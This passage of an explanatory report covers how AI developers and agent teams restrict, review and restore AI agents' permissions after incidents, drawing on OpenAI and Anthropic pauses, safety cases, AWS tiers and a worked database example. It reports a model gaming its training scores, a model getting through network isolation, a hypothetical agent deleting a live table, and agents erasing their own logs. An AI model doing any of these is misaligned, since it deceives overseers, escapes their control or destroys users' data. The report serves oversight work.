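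The distinction also affects the evidence. An agent that returns to work under supervision builds up a record on the tasks people need it for, while a model that resumes training keeps changing, so its earlier record describes a slightly different model. But developers can undo training, whereas they can't undo some of an agent's actions in real use, such as sending an email. In February, after signs that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its scores, Anthropic discarded three days of its training and resumed from an earlier copy.

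| Restriction | What it limited | Evidence for reopening | Outside check | Still closed in the latest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Employees' use | Small replay set, low-severity misses | None named | Anything beyond limited internal use |
| OpenAI, July and August | Research use and RL training | New isolation and monitoring requirements met | METR reviewed the incident; no outside approval of the restart reported | Some smaller runs, as of 1 September |
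| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Break-out tests, followed by repairs | METR and Redwood reported weaknesses but had not verified the fixes | Live internet access; the model in the incident |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Testing of unreleased models | Stronger isolation, live monitoring, rules for partners | METR review planned | None reported |
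| Anthropic's RL environments | Higher-risk training | New classifier | METR review planned | Environments awaiting review or a better classifier |

In every row the company made the decision itself, and none of the accounts names the person who gave final approval. By early September, OpenAI had opened its incident to outsiders more than Anthropic had. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that METR's review of OpenAI's incident was already public, while its review of Anthropic's was still planned. A review of what went wrong doesn't establish that it is safe to start again, because someone would also have to check the repairs before the restart.

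News reports can overstate the scope of a pause. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic described pausing only the higher-risk RL environments. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but according to InfoCom, the company said it decided this independently of any safety incident. If so, the delay is not evidence of how the company responds to failure.

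### Safety cases as a condition for continuing

On 28 September, with its most capable models still paused, OpenAI proposed a more general condition for continuing. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI says AI developers will struggle to match the standards of rigour in aviation and nuclear power.

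When the exit condition is a safety case, engineers have to explain why the failure won't recur, which a fixed period or a run of clean actions doesn't require. The hypothetical company's engineers, for example, might argue that their agent can safely change the database without approval again because it can now reach only the test copy. They might support this with a trial in which the agent tried and failed to connect to the live system. They would also prove that they can restore a deleted table within an hour, and admit that the agent could still email customers by mistake. A colleague who wants to keep the restriction could then challenge a particular claim instead of debating whether six weeks is long enough.

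OpenAI's guidelines cover model alignment, containment and monitoring. They also call for written dissents describing how the training run might go wrong, the ability to pause or reverse training, and investigations of misalignment incidents. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist would have to approve a run, so the proposal is clearer about who decides than any of the earlier accounts. However, all three work for OpenAI and share its interest in finishing the model.

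The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. That is a good amendment, because a blocked attempt is evidence that the containment works but also that the model will test it, and a developer that records only successful breaches loses that second warning. He also worries about relying on a list of risks, which can't include those nobody has thought of. OpenAI had been strengthening its network isolation for weeks before a configuration error let a model through in September.

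The guidelines apply only to RL training, so they would not have governed the long-running model's return to employees. By 18 November OpenAI had partly closed this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved from internal use to public release. It also said it had introduced safety cases, but it doesn't appear to have published one for the 1 October restart, which came three days after the proposal.

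Outside assessors may eventually test such arguments. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, for assessments that it described as complementing its safety cases. Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) objects that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Even on schedule, the work would run until about March 2027, long after the resumption of the training that the assessors might have questioned.

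## How restrictions are recorded, reviewed and lifted

When a team restricts an agent, the change can appear in an incident review, a settings file, the agent's instructions, an access policy and a log. These records serve different purposes, so someone who wants to lift the restriction three months later may have to read several of them to find out what it was for.

### Where a restriction leaves a trace

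Software teams usually write an incident review after a serious failure, with a timeline, an analysis of the causes and a list of follow-up tasks. The review is the best place to find out why a restriction was imposed, but a poor place to find out when it will be lifted. A task such as "require approval for database commands" is marked done once somebody turns approval on, and nothing on the list prompts anyone to reconsider the restriction later.

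An incident review can also stop at too narrow a cause. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other cyber security agencies, recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in the whole system. In the hypothetical company's case, reviewers would ask both why the agent ran the command that deleted the orders table and why a job on test data had access to the live database.

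In Claude Code, a user who answers a command prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a permanent rule to a local settings file, while permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic's documentation says that users can attach a comment when they approve or refuse a single action, but not when they choose an option that saves a rule. A rule may therefore apply for months without an explanation from the user who saved it.

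A settings file's location determines whom its rules apply to, but a list of rules doesn't show why they were added. Teams can keep shared settings in version control, which stores each past version with its author, date and a short message where the engineer can record the reason. Claude Code also backs up its configuration files, but Anthropic says it keeps only the five most recent copies, so a rule's origin could soon disappear from the backups.

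An engineer can use an instruction file to record the reason for a restriction and a date to end or review it, as in "Ask before deleting anything from the live database, because of incident 14; review on 1 April". In Claude Code, such a file influences what the agent tries to do but doesn't change what the program permits. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, similarly favours approval steps built into the system. If an instruction stays in the file after the restriction ends, the agent may keep asking for approvals that nobody requires any more.

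The database or cloud service enforces its own access policy, regardless of the agent's instructions. The policy can set an end date for a permission, after which the agent loses access unless somebody renews it. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's authorisations to a set time or session by default. A team unsure about restoring access could grant it for 30 days at a time.

Action logs record what an agent did and when. If they also record privilege changes, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, they show exactly when a restriction began and ended. But few of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed kept such logs. The Directorate also warns that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that the useful parts are hard to find.

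An agent may also be able to delete its own logs. In one of the Directorate's invented examples, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and its broad permissions let it do both. The guidance recommends denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

A team can spread the information about a restriction across several records if it puts the same incident number in all of them. An engineer who finds an unexplained rule can then look up the review that led to it.

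### Official advice on restoring access

Governments offer more advice on restricting an agent's access than on restoring it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to increase an agent's autonomy in stages, reduce it after failures, and set rules that automatically restrict permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. But they give no waiting period, score or test for restoring access. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports similar advice to increase autonomy only as "confidence and assurance measures mature", a condition that two managers could easily judge differently.

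IMDA advises organisations that detect an anomaly to go back to their original risk assessment and tighten the agent's limits if necessary. This is sensible because a failure may show that the assessment was wrong.

IMDA also describes how Dayos, a business automation company, set limits for an agent that handles IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems.

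Dayos says it will reconsider some of the work it forbids the agent to do once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in practice. It doesn't say how much evidence it would need. Dayos set these limits before the agent went live, so they aren't an example of recovery after a failure.

The National Law Review describes a request for information and a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on agents' identities and permissions. Neither is a standard that a company could follow after an incident.

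### AWS's graduated autonomy

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* supplies the numbers that the official guidance leaves out. It is a vendor's design, built on services that AWS sells. Agents gain permissions by keeping up good scores and lose them when their scores fall:

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
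| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with audits afterwards |

Every agent starts in tier T1, however well it did in tests. Before each action, a program checks for warning signs such as passwords in the command, destructive operations or text known to hijack agents. A gateway outside the agent then applies the access policies for the agent's tier to the action. Afterwards, the system evaluates the outcome and updates the agent's score.

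The score covers the latest 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. An agent with a zero for safety and perfect marks for everything else would score 80, which falls in the "trusted" range. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it moves down immediately, whatever its total.

Promotion takes longer. The agent's score must stay at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window. An agent therefore needs 76 to enter T3 but can stay there until its score falls to the bottom of the range, at 71. The gap prevents small score changes from moving the agent back and forth between tiers.

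The system changes permissions by adding or removing a prohibition. In Cedar, the policy language AWS uses, a rule that forbids an action overrides every rule that permits it. During probation, a rule forbids the agent from writing, executing or deleting. Promotion removes that rule, and demotion restores it. Demotion is quick because nobody has to find and edit each permission. But promotion restores any permissions the rule was overriding. If the hypothetical company demoted its agent without narrowing its access to the live database, a later promotion could restore the access that let it delete the orders table.

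Fifty actions is also a short record. The hypothetical agent takes 200 actions a day, so it could fill the window in a couple of hours, and only about one of the 50 actions would touch the database. It could regain its database permissions largely by writing good tests. A separate score for database commands would solve that problem, but the agent would then need two and a half weeks to fill the window. Even 50 database commands without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

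It's unclear whether one deleted table would lead to a demotion, because AWS doesn't give the safety minimum or the formula for the safety score. If the score were the percentage of actions that were safe, one deletion in 50 actions would lower it from 100 to 98. The only single event AWS names as a trigger for demotion is a detected attempt to hijack the agent.

The design also requires a trial before release whenever the agent's prompt, configuration or tools change. A single unauthorised action in an adversarial case blocks the new version. In live use, the system adds a few artificial cases with known correct behaviour. These can show how the agent acts without a reviewer, before it makes a real mistake.

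AWS reports no measured results, such as how often agents moved between tiers or whether failures became rarer. It offers its thresholds as a starting template and doesn't explain how it chose them. In a separate post about claims processing, AWS says most production systems stay in "supervised autonomy" for a long time, so few may ever reach the top tier.

### One developer's earned autonomy

In *Earned Autonomy*, the game developer Schachter describes a system he built for agents that handle email, invoices and support requests. It keeps a separate Beta distribution for each agent and kind of task, so good work on expense reports doesn't give an agent permission to email publishers. The system adds one success when the user approves an action and two failures when the user dismisses one.

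An approval counts for less if the user edited the agent's draft first. Small edits reduce the credit to 0.7 of a success, and a draft that the user mostly rewrote earns nothing or counts as half a failure. Before Schachter added this rule, agents were earning full autonomy with work that users had corrected. The rule partly solves that problem, and he considers it the system's most useful feature.

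The system has four levels of autonomy. At the highest, the agent acts immediately. At the next, it waits 10 to 20 minutes so that the user can cancel. At the third, it drafts actions for approval, and at the lowest it can only observe and report. An agent can act immediately only if its estimated success rate is at least 85% and that estimate has little uncertainty. The system also asks for approval when the stakes, multiplied by the estimated failure rate and the uncertainty, are high enough, so high stakes alone may not trigger a request.

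Deleting the orders table would have little effect under these rules. After 400 approved database commands, the agent would have 401 successes and one failure, including the starting values. If the deletion added two failures, the estimated success rate would still be 401/404, or 99.3%. It would take 35 dismissals in a row to bring the rate below 85%. The check on stakes wouldn't restrict the agent either, because uncertainty is tiny after 400 actions. Even at the highest stakes, the result would be about a tenth of the value in Schachter's example of a routine support request that the agent handles without asking.

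Schachter says an agent needs a long clean record to leave the lowest level, but an agent at that level can't propose actions, so it can't build one. It would instead leave because time had passed. If a score has had no update for a week, the system reduces its counts of approvals and dismissals by 5% a day, which makes the score more uncertain. For an agent with ten approvals and five dismissals, the score would become uncertain enough after about five weeks to return the agent to drafting, even though it had done nothing to show that it had improved.

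Schachter says this decay caught a real decline. After a model update made one agent's publisher emails worse, the agent dropped from acting alone to drafting within two weeks, although nobody had flagged the problem. But shrinking both counts together mainly increases uncertainty and barely changes the estimated success rate, so an agent whose emails were still good might also have dropped if users had stopped rating them. His account is the only evidence for the system, and he is building a product for game teams based on such agents.

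### Four ways to end a restriction

A fixed review date keeps a restriction from lasting only because everyone has forgotten it. But by then the agent may have done no relevant work, or the team may still not know the cause of the failure. If nobody acts on that date, a requirement to approve low-stakes edits can expire automatically, but a requirement to approve live deletions should continue until somebody decides to end it.

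Ending a restriction after a set number of clean actions ties the decision to the agent's work, but the team has to count relevant actions. At four database commands per working day, the hypothetical agent would complete about 85 in 30 days. If one in 20 commands deletes something, only about four of those would be deletions. Counting only deletions would be more relevant, but reaching even 50 would take nearly a year.

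A test that reproduces the failure can show within hours whether a repair worked. The team should first check that the old setup fails the test. Suppose the old setup chooses the wrong database in three of ten trials. If the repair changed nothing, the chance of ten clean trials in a row would be less than 3%. If the old setup passes every time, the team hasn't reproduced the failure, and a pass after the repair means little. Like OpenAI's replays, such a test covers only failures that people already know about. The test is simpler when the repair has removed the agent's access to the live database, because engineers need only confirm that the database refuses the connection.

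A person deciding whether to lift a restriction can consider things no rule anticipated, such as a near miss or an unfamiliar kind of task. But an engineer who is tired of approving commands may want to lift it too early, while a colleague who had to apologise to customers may never want to lift it. AWS's *Build trust through identity, guardrails, and observability* recommends governance boards that approve changes to agents' capabilities. A board has less at stake in any one restriction, but it also knows less about the agent's daily work and may take weeks to meet.

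A new model or constant human review affects these exit conditions differently:

| Exit condition | If the model changes midway | If a person reviews every action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The restriction may end after the new model has worked for only a day | The date arrives without evidence of unsupervised work |
| Count of clean actions | The count mixes two models unless the team restarts or discounts it | The count includes successes that depended on the reviewer |
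| Test that reproduces the failure | The team can repeat the test | The team can still run the test without a reviewer |
| A person's judgement | The person may not know about the change | The person may credit the agent with the reviewer's care |

A team can respond to a new model only if someone notices the change. IMDA reports that at PwC Singapore, the team that builds a report-writing agent monitors model changes instead of leaving this to the agent's users. If the hypothetical team recorded the model version with each result, it could separate evidence about the old model from evidence about the new one.

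A team can't learn how an agent behaves without review until it lets the agent work unreviewed. If the team reviews everything until the agent has proved that it needs no review, the restriction can never end. The team can instead start by letting the agent work unreviewed on a copy of the database, then allow live actions that are easy to reverse and check them afterwards.

### A record for the deleted table

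The hypothetical company could keep one record for the whole restriction, adding a column at each review instead of overwriting the old entries:

| | 2 March: start | 1 April: after 30 days | 13 April: partial restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old permission | Any database command without approval | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Failure | Agent deleted the live orders table while clearing test data | Unchanged; loss estimated at $8,000 | Unchanged |
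| Suspected cause | Agent confused the live database with the test copy | The "test" connection setting pointed to the live database | Confirmed in a trial |
| Restriction | An engineer approves each command | Unchanged | Approval for live commands only |
| Actions covered | All database commands, about four a day | Unchanged | Live database commands, about one a day |
| Exit condition | Find the cause, repair it and test the repair | Old settings reach the live database in a trial; new settings can't | Live deletions: none. Other live changes: hourly backups and a successful practice restore |
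| Review date | 1 April | 13 April | 1 June |
| Owner | Database lead | Database lead | Database lead |
| Model | Version A | Version B since 23 March | Version B |
| Outcome | Table restored from backup; most of a day's orders lost | 84 commands proposed, one refused; restriction kept because nobody has run the trial | Trial passed; no approval needed on the test copy |

The record of a restriction should include the permission the agent had before, because people forget it. Months later, a new engineer might assume that the agent had always needed approval, or give it access it never had while trying to restore the old permission.

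By 1 April the agent had worked for a month with almost no errors, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed because the model had changed during that time, and only 28 of the 84 proposed commands came from the current version. An engineer had also refused a command that would have removed a column still in use. The team kept the restriction for another 12 days because the exit condition had not yet been met.

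The engineers ran the trial with a command that only reads data. The old settings connected to the live database and the new ones didn't. This was good evidence for lifting the restriction on the test copy, whichever model the agent used, because the new settings give it no way to reach live data from there. The trial didn't test whether the agent could safely change the live database when it was supposed to, and the refused command was a reason for caution, so every live change still needed the team's approval.

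The database lead still has to update the settings to match the record. In Claude Code, a rule that asks for approval takes precedence over a rule that allows the same command, even if the second rule is more specific. Adding a rule that allows commands on the test copy would leave the prompts in place, so the lead has to replace the old rule with a narrower one. Anthropic warns that these rules match the text of a command and can miss the same program run in another way. The live database should therefore have a separate password, which the agent receives only after an engineer approves the command.

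On 1 June the lead can check whether hourly backups are in place and whether a practice restore has worked. If both conditions are met, the agent can make other live changes without approval, but an engineer still approves deletions. If either is not met, the restriction stays, and the lead adds a column that gives the reason and a new review date.
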